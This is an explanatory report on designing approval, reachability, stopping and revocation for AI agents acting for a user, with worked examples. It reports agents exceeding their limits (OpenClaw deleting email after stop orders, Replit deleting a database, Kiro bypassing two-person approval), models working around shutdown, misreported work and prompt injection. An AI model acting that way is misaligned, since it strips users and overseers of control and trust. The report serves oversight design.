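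The classifier does worse on real cases. In the earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude Code had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. An instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes systems.

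People who face too many requests also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that someone whose agent keeps asking can't start a large task and walk away. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A strict design can therefore protect users less than a looser one if it leads them to disable the checks.

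As programmers gain experience with an agent, they shift from approving its steps to interrupting it when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. Joan isn't watching the agent, so she needs a few approval requests that she will take seriously.

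The same research suggests that a few questions may be enough. Only 0.8% of the actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, so asking only about those would mean eight questions per thousand actions. But an AI model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that mostly sends money would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

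### What people want to approve

The formula treats approval purely as a way to catch errors. People also want it to avoid what Pochampally, An and Chen call delegation regret in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026). A user with delegation regret may think the agent did the work well, but regrets that it acted without asking her permission first.

In one study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The files and the email account existed only for the study. After each task, the students rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

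| Task | Wish for approval | Trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare three internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 2.40 | 3.80 |

All 20 people objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see it first. One had told the agent to send it and still thought the email should have been held until a person had reviewed it. Users may therefore not regard an instruction to do a task as approval of the final step. If Joan says "write to the neighbour about the fence", she may expect to hear the letter before it is sent.

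Pochampally and colleagues classed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, yet students wanted approval for it least. They conclude that high stakes alone don't make students want approval, and suggest that students want it when an action is irreversible and visible to someone else. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. In the submission task, the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it, so there was no consequential act to approve. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways. The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, at 3.70, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality.

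The schedule led to a milder complaint. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer, and one objected that it hadn't mentioned it. "Act and report" would have addressed that without the agent having to ask another question.

Five tasks in 45 minutes can't tire anyone the way 50 requests can, so the study measures what people want to approve before fatigue begins. Its findings support letting Joan put any kind of action in "ask first", whatever the formula gives. For example, a $20 birthday gift to a friend falls well below the $57 line, but she may still want to decide on it herself because it is a gift from her.

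### Why the agent's confidence is a weak trigger

The model's stated confidence is not enough to decide when the agent should ask, because it is at best an estimate of p. Suppose that confidence is 98% for both a $12 phone top-up and a $900 transfer, and neither sum could be recovered. With d at 0.7, asking about the top-up is worth about $0.17 and asking about the transfer is worth $12.60. If each question costs $0.80, the agent should ask only about the transfer.

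An agent can also be confident when it is wrong. It will have no doubt to report if it mistakes a shared computer for a test machine or follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page. In cases of delegation regret, the agent can be right about the content but wrong to act. Anthropic's classifier therefore receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something it should block. The classifier did worse on its test cases when the company included those explanations and the results of earlier steps.

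Some evidence suggests that agents stop more often when a task is hard. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In a sample of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice of approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

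The agent still has good reason to ask an extra question when the model's confidence is low, but it shouldn't skip a question that the sorting requires because confidence is high. If a provider wants to use the model's estimate as p, it should compare the estimates with results. If 6% of payments turn out wrong when the model reported 98% confidence, p is 0.06 for those payments rather than 0.02, and the break-even loss is $19 instead of $57.

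### Searching before asking, and sharing one person's attention

Sometimes an agent needs a fact rather than permission. Joan's agent may need to know which of two pharmacies she prefers, and the answer may be in her old receipts. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use a mathematical model to work out when an agent should keep looking for a missing fact and when it should ask. In each of the model's equal time periods, the agent can search or do other work, and it can leave a question waiting while it does either. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The agent can't tell whether the fact is in the records, so each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed.

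For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, and both are numbers of failed searches. At one, the agent asks. At the other, it stops searching while its question waits for an answer. Once it has asked, and while the person is unavailable, another search is worth making if

q × (h + w / a) > s

where q is the chance that the search succeeds, h the cost of the person's time to answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and s the cost of a search. The average wait for the person is 1/a periods, so the bracket holds what a successful search would save.

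In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The person is available half the time, h and w are 1, and s is 0.1. Once the agent has asked, it should keep searching until five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

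An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply but not while it searches for the answer itself. Being able to withdraw a question also favors asking early, since the agent can cancel the question if it finds the answer first. In one example, this option raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75% but still lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. A provider that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore make them worse.

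The two thresholds don't determine what to do when several agents share one person. Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed ranking that scores each question only on its own task is always best. In their example, one question is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, and another is less urgent and harder to look up. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent one first. If there is also a third question that only she can answer, she should start with the less urgent one, because the urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third.

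Their method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates the penalty for the delays that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person, then adds up the penalties for all pairs. Suppose each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 on one task and 1 on another, both need an answer from the person, and she is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, at 1 per period, so sharing her adds a penalty of 2. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible penalty on average, and its penalty was 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules for when to ask.

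Another test of the policy used AI agents choosing suppliers and a script playing the person. When she was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% compared with one that ignored the sharing. In the other three conditions it saved 2.5% or less. Each condition had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them.

The model treats every answer as correct, however many questions the person has already been asked, but evidence from the coding testers suggests otherwise. A company whose clerk answers for dozens of agents could use the policy to order the questions she receives, but it would have to measure separately how carefully she answers the fiftieth. Joan has only one agent, so the simpler lesson is enough. The agent should check her receipts before calling her, and if it finds the pharmacy's name while waiting for her to call back, it should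 drop the question.

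## Reaching a user who is away, and what happens if there is no answer

At nine on a Monday morning, Joan's agent finds an electricity bill for $240, due in 48 hours. The bill is above the $160 cap she set, so the agent has to ask before it pays, but Joan is at the shops. For her answer to count, the agent has to hold the payment, get the question to her, confirm that the answer is from Joan, and check that the bill hasn't changed in the meantime. It also needs a rule for what to do if she never answers.

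### Suspending the payment

An agent waiting for Joan to get home has to save its work and stop, because its provider may restart the computer and a running agent would lose its place. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* calls this operation "Escalate". Escalate suspends the agent, registers the question with someone who has more authority, and resumes the work only when a response arrives. If the action is about to take effect, the software saves the full order, a checkpoint from just before it, and an idempotency token, which is a unique reference that lets the bank recognise a repeated order and carry it out only once.

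The "someone" can be another AI agent or an automated workflow, so a builder who wants Joan to decide has to name her as the approver. Besides approving or rejecting the action, she can change it. For example, she could tell the agent to pay $160 now and leave the rest.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, has a working version of this. The client is the program that runs Joan's agent, and the server is the program in front of a tool, such as a bill-payment service. A server's request for information or consent from the user is called an elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out the exchange:

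1. The client asks the server to pay the bill.
2. The server doesn't pay. It replies that it needs input, and sends the question along with a block of saved state.
3. The client puts the question to Joan and collects her answer.
4. The client sends the original request again, with her answer and the saved state attached.

The server doesn't have to store anything between the second and fourth steps. But the saved state passes through the client, which may be faulty or hostile, so the server must be able to detect tampering wherever the state affects what it will authorise. The server should also include Joan's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the state, so that only Joan can use the approval, and only for that bill.

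These measures don't stop the same approval from working twice. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* notes that the "resume is a retry." If the connection drops after the server has paid but before the client receives confirmation, the client may send the request again, and Joan pays $480. To prevent this, the server has to keep a record of the tokens it has already used.

A short expiry time also suits a user at a keyboard better than one who is away. For longer jobs, *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an addition to MCP in which the server gives the job an identifier and the client checks on it at intervals. When the job needs an answer, its status changes to show this, and the client can supply the answer hours later. Each question has its own key, which the server may not reuse within the job, so a late reply to one question can't approve another.

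An MCP server may send a user a question, called an elicitation, only while it is handling a request from the client. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this way "A user is never prompted out of nowhere." It also means that the electricity company's agent can't use an elicitation to warn Joan of a disconnection unless her own agent has contacted it first.

### Approval on a separate device

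Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets the builder choose the interface, so the client could phone Joan and read the question aloud. The form can be a single yes-or-no field with a default value, which clients that support defaults should fill in beforehand. For an approval, the default should be "no", because if the form started at "yes", a careless keypress would approve the payment.

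A server may not use these forms to collect passwords, payment credentials or other secrets that authorise a transaction. It has to send the user to a web page instead, and Joan can't open one. If she approves payments with a PIN, the phone system should check the PIN itself and pass on only the result.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually shortened to CIBA, is an older standard that lets a person use a service on one device and prove her identity and consent on another. The service contacts her identity provider directly rather than through her browser, so she need not be at a screen when the request begins. Identity companies now market this for AI agents. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes an agent that starts a request and a user who approves it later, at her convenience.

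WorkOS, which sells login software, describes a version in which the agent sends an identifier for the user, the permission it wants, a short message for her, and the length of time it will wait. By default, Ubisecure fills the message with a random event number, so that a user with two screens in front of her can check that both show the same one. Joan has nothing to compare the number with, and she would learn nothing about the bill from it. NHI Management Group, an industry body, gives better advice for agents, which is to name the exact action, its object and its consequence.

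CIBA can also require the user to supply a secret code before a service can start a request on her device, as Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains. The code stops a stranger who knows only her phone number from pestering her with requests. But Joan isn't there when her agent starts a request, so the agent would have to store the code, and anyone who broke into the agent would get it.

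The remaining difficulty is that Joan's phone doesn't run apps, so she can't use itsme, an identity app that supports a flow based on CIBA. Her provider would have to use an ordinary phone call in place of the second device.

### Choosing a channel

No trial seems to have compared how well different channels work for approving an agent's actions, so the entries below are design judgements.

| Channel | Whom it can reach | Delay | Reading needed | Exposure to fraud |
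|---|---|---|---|---|
| App notice | People with a smartphone, the app and a data connection | Arrives in seconds, but may go unseen for hours | Yes, unless the phone reads it aloud | Lower, since it appears in an app the user installed |
| Text message | Nearly anyone with a mobile phone | Arrives in seconds, but may go unread for days | Yes | High; sender names are easy to fake and links can lead anywhere |
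| Recorded call | Anyone who picks up | None if she answers; otherwise hours until the next attempt | No | High; anyone can copy a recording |
| Call from a human | Anyone who picks up | Depends on staff and their hours | No | High; a fraudster can hold a conversation too |

A notice or a text works better than a call when the user is away, because it is still there when they come back. For Joan, a text can only back up a call, and a delivery receipt doesn't count as an answer because it shows only that the message reached her phone.

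Neither a recorded call nor a human one requires Joan to read, and the evidence on keypads and speech suggests accepting replies in either form. A recorded call costs little and can go out at once, so it makes sense to use it first. A human caller can explain why the bill is so high and can hear if Joan is confused. If the provider can afford only one human call, it should save that call for the final attempt, because there will be no time to try again if there is a misunderstanding.

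### A genuine call that sounds like a scam

The agent's call is alarming for Joan. An unexpected voice tells her that a bill is due, that time is short and that she should press a key to send money. Fraudsters make the same kind of call, so she would be sensible to hang up. She can't trust the number on her screen, because callers can fake it.

Written requests have the same problem. A sample request in the documentation of Transmit Security, an identity company, produces an email that tells the user to "click on the following link to approve the access". Fraud training teaches people not to click links like that. The sample also sets an expiry of 600 seconds, so a builder who copied it would give Joan ten minutes to answer a question that can wait until tomorrow.

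A known callback number is one remedy. When Joan first gets her agent, the provider gives her a card with a phone number, or someone stores the number under a single key on her handset. When the agent calls, it says only that a payment needs her attention and asks her to ring the usual number, without reading it out or asking for a decision. If she dials the number herself, she reaches the provider no matter who made the first call.

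A fraudster can still tell Joan that the number has changed and give her a new one. On some landlines he can also stay on the line after she hangs up, play a dial tone, and pretend to answer when she dials. Some users won't bother to ring back. Calling back helps Joan confirm that she has reached the provider, but it doesn't prove to the provider that the caller is Joan, since somebody else could ring the same number and fake her number.

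Joan doesn't have to make a second call if she picks a phrase beforehand, such as the name of a childhood dog, and the agent opens every call with it. The agent must say the phrase first and never ask her for it, or a fraudster could ring up and ask too. Anyone who hears the phrase can reuse it, so the agent shouldn't leave it on her voicemail. The larger weakness is that Joan has to notice when the phrase is missing, while a stranger is telling her that her electricity is about to be cut off.

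An agreed phrase is probably enough for a large bill from her usual supplier. For a new payee, where a mistake could cost her the whole sum, the callback is worth the extra effort. Neither protects her if someone has broken into the provider, because the intruder could place calls using the right phrase and answer calls to the right number.

The provider also has to know that it is dealing with Joan. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to rely on a user's own statement of who she is, and describes an attack that shows why. Alice, a malicious user, asks a server to connect to an outside account. The server gives her a link for approving the connection, and she tricks another user, Bob, into opening it. Bob logs in, thinking he is connecting his account for his own use, and Alice's session gains access to it. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who completes the approval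 is the one who started the request.

The attack would also work by phone. A fraudster could open an account with Joan's provider and register her number as his own. The provider itself would then call Joan and ask her to approve something for him. The provider can prevent this by confirming each number when someone registers it and by naming the account holder in every call.

When someone presses a key on Joan's phone, the provider learns only that this person has her phone. That might be enough to approve the electricity bill, but paying a new payee should also require a PIN. Refusing a payment should never require one, because a visitor who refuses a payment on Joan's phone only delays it, while a forgotten PIN could leave Joan unable to stop one.

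### Recording the answer and checking the facts again

MCP allows three replies. "Accept" and "decline" are explicit choices, while "cancel" covers a user who closes the window or whose browser fails to load the page. After a decline the server might offer an alternative, and after a cancel it might ask again later. On the phone, Joan could press 1 to pay and 2 to refuse, and hanging up would count as a cancel. If she presses 7, or her voicemail picks up, the agent should treat that as a cancel too. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard with the same three replies, requires software to treat any reply it doesn't recognise as a cancel.

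When the server sends a web link, an "accept" reply confirms only that the user agreed to open it. The client receives no direct report of what happened on the page and gets the result by repeating its original request. If a builder logs that "accept" as approval, the agent could pay a bill before the user has seen it.

The agent should store the exact question it asked Joan, the number it dialled, the key she pressed and the time. Somebody can then check the record if she later says she approved $140, not $240.

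Her approval may be hours old by the time the agent acts on it, and she may have paid the bill in person in the meantime. The OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind CIBA, has drafted a specification called AARP for requests that must meet a further condition before they can go ahead. AARP treats an approval as "one input to a fresh decision". Zhu and Cai make a related distinction between a task record that lets an agent resume its work and lasting authority to do that work.

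For the $240 bill, the agent should check that the money is still owed, that the amount and account number haven't changed, and that Joan's account can cover the payment. If the company has raised the bill to $260, her approval no longer covers it and the agent has to ask again. If the company has corrected it to $140, the payment falls under her cap and needs no approval. The agent's own authority may also have lapsed. Under the five-plane architecture, each delegated permission expires, so Joan could approve a payment that her agent no longer has the right to make.

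### When nobody answers

The default on silence is what the agent does when a request gets no answer in the time allowed. Every system has one, even if nobody chose it. The definition of Escalate contains no time limit, so the agent could wait indefinitely while the bill went unpaid. In Chang and McCaffrey's extension, the server can set a lifetime for a job. Once that lifetime has passed, the server may mark the job as failed and delete it, which amounts to cancelling it. A builder who wants a different default can add a deadline with "Defer", another of the architecture's operations. When the deadline passes, the software evaluates the case again and can choose a different response.

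Holding is the right default when delay does little harm. A birthday gift to a friend can wait until Joan picks up the phone. The agent can sometimes reduce the harm, for instance by asking the electricity company for another week. A hold still needs an end date, or her agent will accumulate half-finished payments that she has forgotten about.

Cancelling an unanswered request makes sense if the request is time-limited, such as accepting an offer that ends on Friday, or if it looked suspicious from the start. If a letter gives new bank details for the electricity company and Joan never confirms them, the agent should drop the change. If it held the request instead, she might approve it three weeks later just because she was tired.

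Whether to proceed depends partly on the relative costs. Let p again be the chance of an error and L the loss it would cause, and let D be the cost of failing to make a correct payment on time. Proceeding is cheaper when

p × L < (1 − p) × D

which simplifies to

p < D / (D + L)

Suppose the electricity company charges $15 for a late payment and credits any overpayment to Joan's next bill, so paying a wrong bill costs her about $10 in lost use of the money. On cost alone, the agent should pay unless the chance that the bill is wrong is at least 15 / (15 + 10), or 60%. If the bill gives a new account number, Joan could lose the whole $240, and the threshold falls to 15 / (15 + 240), or about 6%. Few people would put the chance of fraud below that, so the agent should hold the payment.

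Lower cost doesn't give the agent permission to pay over the cap. If it does so whenever Joan misses its calls, the cap only requires it to phone first. Her silence isn't consent, so she must have agreed to the exception beforehand, for example by telling the agent to pay the electricity company up to $300 if it can't reach her. Paying by default when she doesn't answer also creates a security risk, because it gives a thief a reason to keep her from answering, perhaps by flooding her phone with calls. He would gain nothing by this if the agent held the payment instead.

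The agent can also turn to a trusted contact, someone the user has named in advance to decide on her behalf or be told of a problem. This is worth the loss of privacy when both a delay and a mistake would do serious harm. Joan's contact is her daughter, Ruth. Even if Ruth can only hold payments, she can drive over and find out why her mother isn't answering.

The electricity company's agent should give Joan's silence even less weight, since she never gave the agent any authority. If it phones to warn her of a disconnection and nobody answers, it should put the disconnection on hold and pass the case to the company's staff.

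Whatever the default, the agent shouldn't keep calling until it gets an answer. NHI Management Group advises builders to log an expired request and report it to the system running the agent, without retrying automatically. If the agent called Joan every ten minutes, she would eventually say yes just to stop the calls. Planning a fixed number of calls in advance avoids this.

### Forty-eight hours and three calls

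Suppose Joan answers any given call with probability 0.4 and Ruth with probability 0.5. Suppose also that Joan has authorised Ruth to decide about electricity bills, and that whoever answers makes a decision. The agent calls Joan three times at different hours, then tries Ruth, and leaves the final night for the payment to go through.

| Time | Step | Chance that it settles the matter | Running total |
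|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | First call to Joan | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | Second call to Joan | 0.240 | 0.640 |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Third call to Joan | 0.144 | 0.784 |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | Call to Ruth | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | Default on silence | 0.108 | 1.000 |

Joan misses all three calls with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the agent reaches her with probability 0.784. Ruth answers in half of the remaining cases, which raises the total to 0.892. The default applies in about one case in nine, compared with more than one in five if the agent couldn't call Ruth.

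These figures assume that each missed call tells us nothing about the next, which is optimistic. Joan may have missed the first call because she is in hospital, and then she will miss the others too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she is out of reach for the whole two days, and that otherwise she answers half of her calls. Her average for a single call is still 0.4, but three calls now reach her with probability

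0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.70

With Ruth included, the total chance of getting an answer is 0.85, and the default applies in 15% of cases instead of 11%. More calls wouldn't help much. If the calls were independent, ten of them would reach Joan more than 99% of the time, but here the chance of reaching her can't exceed 80%, however many calls are made. Whether Ruth answers isn't independent either, since she may be sitting beside her mother's hospital bed with her phone off.

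An answered call can also fail. If Joan mistakes one in five of the calls she answers for a scam and hangs up, the chance that a call produces a decision drops from 0.4 to 0.32. If the calls are independent, the chance of getting a decision from three calls is then 0.69, and including Ruth raises it to 0.84. Agreeing on a good phrase to identify real calls could help as much as making an extra call.

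### Reporting what the agent did

All of this assumes the agent recognised that it should ask. If it pays the wrong bill without asking, Joan can dispute the payment only once she knows about it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before a small deviation becomes a serious failure.

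People may be least likely to see the failures they consider most serious. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and coding for *Babysitting AI Agents*. With a language model's help, they identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in ways its user didn't expect, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. A check against human labels suggests the model missed about a third of the failures. The posts included 276 accounts of agents taking a consequential step without asking and 81 of agents asking needlessly. Those counts don't measure how often either happens, because people post about what annoys them.

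The team then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated, from 1 to 5, how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated more severe also tended to be rated harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Failures that were both severe and hard to notice included getting round a security control, acting without asking, giving too much power to other agents, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Needless questions scored 1.93 for severity, compared with 4.24 for getting round a security control.

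These are expectations, and nobody tested whether the participants would have caught the failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Familiarity may explain part of the correlation, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. It probably doesn't explain most of the correlation, because experience shifted severity ratings by only 0.6 to 0.84 points, while the category averages ranged from 1.83 to 4.24. The participants were also mostly young professionals, nearly half of them in software engineering. Many could inspect an agent's changes line by line, so Joan would notice less than they would.

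One participant had learned to check the files an agent had changed before accepting its summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or replays, because an agent may describe its own work incorrectly. Joan can't use a screenshot, but software outside the agent can produce a spoken report from records other than the agent's account. The first four rows below cover the failures that users judged severe and hard to notice. The last row covers the exposure of private information, which they rated almost as severe as bypassing a security control.

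| Possible failure | What the report must tell Joan | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a payment it never made | Whether the money left, how much, and who received it | The bank's records |
| It acts without asking | Each payment, message or change she didn't approve, and the rule that allowed it | The software that enforces her limits |
| It gets round a security control | Any check that failed or was switched off, and any change to her limits | A log that the agent can't edit |
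| It gives work to other agents | Who else acted for her, and what they could reach | The record of permissions granted |
| It exposes private information | What it sent, and to whom | The record of outgoing messages |

The report should also cover what she can still change, by when, and how. It has to be short enough to hear in one go, so it should start with whatever she didn't approve or can't easily reverse. After two missed days, the report might be: "We paid the electricity company $240 on Tuesday night. You didn't answer, so we followed your rule for electricity bills. The bank confirms the payment. You can question it by ringing your usual number."

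It should end with specific questions. When the 73 participants were asked an open question about a time an agent had let them down on a task, only 36 described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When they were shown scenarios, at least some participants recognised each category from their own experience. Joan will probably answer "yes" to "Was everything all right this week?", but "Did you expect us to pay a plumber $90?" gives her a specific payment to recognise.

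Fraudsters can fake reports too, and most people would be frightened enough to key in their PIN if a caller said it would cancel a $900 payment. A genuine report should therefore never ask for Joan's PIN, and she should question a payment only by ringing the number on her card.

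## Stopping an agent, withdrawing its authority and undoing its actions

Suppose Joan's weekly report mentions a $90 payment to a plumber she never hired, and she rings the number on her card. She wants the payments to stop, the agent not to restart by itself tonight, and her $90 back. A single "stop" button can't do all of that, because the provider runs the agent, her bank controls its access to her account, and the plumber has the money.

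### Four controls and what each leaves running

A pause suspends the agent's work and keeps its place so the agent can resume later. A stop ends the task. Revocation withdraws the credentials or permissions that let the agent act, whether or not it is running. An undo reverses something the agent has done.

| Control | What it changes | What it can leave in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no further steps for now | Other agents it started; orders that a bank or shop has accepted; deadlines |
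| Stop | The task ends | All of the above, and any queued job that will start the agent again |
| Revocation | Services refuse the agent's new requests | Orders they accepted earlier; copies of data the agent already took |
| Undo | One finished action no longer stands | The agent, which may do the same thing again |

When Joan rings, her agent may have several things under way. Her bank has accepted an order to pay the plumber another $90 on Friday. A sub-agent, a second agent that the first one started for part of a job, is comparing electricity tariffs. A queued job checks for new bills every night. The agent has also sent her neighbour a letter about the fence, which has just arrived and cannot be recalled. If the provider stops only the main agent, the bank still pays on Friday, the sub-agent may keep working with its own copy of the permissions, and the nightly job starts a new copy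 of the agent at midnight.

Queues are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens until they run. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected at Carnegie Mellon University, an attacker got into the control panel of an agent that traded cryptocurrency and planted instructions there. Nobody noticed the waiting instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. In another, an Australian telecoms company's software kept mistakenly sending technicians to faults while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software would not have recalled the technicians who were already on the road.

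Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately. Some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether anyone has withdrawn it, so a token that lasts an hour can give a revoked agent up to an hour more. Revocation also does not retrieve what the agent has already copied. After the owners of more than 20,000 code repositories had made them private, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored material from them, including keys to other systems. The owner of a leaked key has to replace it.

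Revocation also works badly when an agent uses a person's credentials. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. If an agent has its own credentials, an administrator can limit or withdraw them without affecting the engineer's. Similarly, if Joan's agent uses her bank login, she can shut it out only by changing her password, and then she has to learn the new one.

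### A safe order of steps

The order matters because one control can remove the means of using another. If the provider revokes the agent's access to the bank first, it may lose its only quick way of cancelling Friday's payment. For an ordinary fault, a sensible order is:

1. Block new actions. The software between the agent and its tools refuses any request to spend, send or delete, including requests from sub-agents.
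2. Cancel whatever will take effect soonest, at the company that now holds the order.
3. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and the queued jobs that would restart them.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials at each service, and replace any password or key it could have copied.
5. Check the bank's and other companies' own records for anything still moving.
6. Undo finished actions, starting with the one that will soonest become permanent.
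7. Give essential work, such as Joan's prescriptions, to somebody else before she runs out.

Blocking comes first because it is quick and gives people time for the other steps. The provider should also copy the agent's records before anyone deletes its files, or Joan will have less to show the plumber. But if an intruder may control the agent or the provider, her bank should revoke the access first, since the intruder might interfere with the provider's controls.

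### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Instead it began clearing the inbox. At 6:00 p.m. she messaged from her phone to ask what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer it was running on and ended its processes. The software developer Willison preserved her account and a description of her screenshot.

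Two controls failed, for different reasons. One was Yue's instruction to wait, which was only text in a conversation. It had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room. Yue says the agent lost the instruction in the process. Compaction couldn't have removed a limit set in the agent's permissions, such as read-only access to her mail.

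As far as outsiders can tell, Yue's messages failed because the software did not recognize them as commands to stop. PC Gamer reported a reply to Yue claiming that "stop" alone would have ended the run, and noted that she had tried variations but never the word by itself. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software currently aborts a run when a whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list. Any other message normally goes to the model as guidance, which it receives at the next break in its work. The list now includes all three of Yue's orders. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published just after the incident, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" and allow for punctuation after a phrase.

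This makes the case weaker evidence of a disobedient model than many accounts suggest. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes an agent that "ignored her commands". That could mean either that the model disregarded an order or that the software failed to recognise one. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues record more than 200 emails "irreversibly deleted", but the commands in the screenshot mention the trash, where Gmail usually keeps messages for 30 days. The reports all trace back to Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledged that the episode might not be real.

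It made no difference to Yue whether the software or the model was at fault, and that is the main argument against sending a stop through the model. The model has to receive the message, interpret it correctly, prioritize it over its other instructions and end the work, and a failure at any of those steps leaves the agent running. An enforced stop skips these steps because software outside the model ends the process or refuses its requests, whatever the model produces. Researchers have also reported that some models worked around shutdown instructions in tests.

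The Replit case in Wang and colleagues' collection shows the same weakness, though the instruction was clear. In July 2025 a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes to his code or systems. The agent still had permission to delete his production database, and it did. If the software had withdrawn that permission while the instruction was in force, the command would have failed.

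Enforced stops can also miss some of what an agent is running. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a June fix for a fault that made the stop command useless while a user's compaction command was running. The software had never registered the compaction as an active run, so it found nothing to abort. According to OpenClaw's instructions, users should also ask the agent to end certain background processes, so part of the stop still depends on the model. A builder has to list everything the agent can start and make the stop apply to each item.

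Requiring an exact phrase prevents accidental stops. If any message containing "stop" ended the task, "stop by the pharmacy" would end it too. A builder can avoid both missed and accidental stops by having the agent pause on a loose match and ask the user what she meant. A mistaken pause delays the task by only a few seconds, whereas Yue lost part of her inbox when her agent didn't stop. She later complained to the agent that she had been unable to stop it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it apologised and promised not to do it again, but this gave her no more control over it.

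### What 695 incidents record about losing control

Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in total, for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and checked each against its news sources. They excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and people.

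An incident counted as low-autonomy if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high-autonomy if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. The 12 failure modes were developed from the incidents over more than 16 rounds of revision, and an incident can count under several modes.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
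|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | The user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
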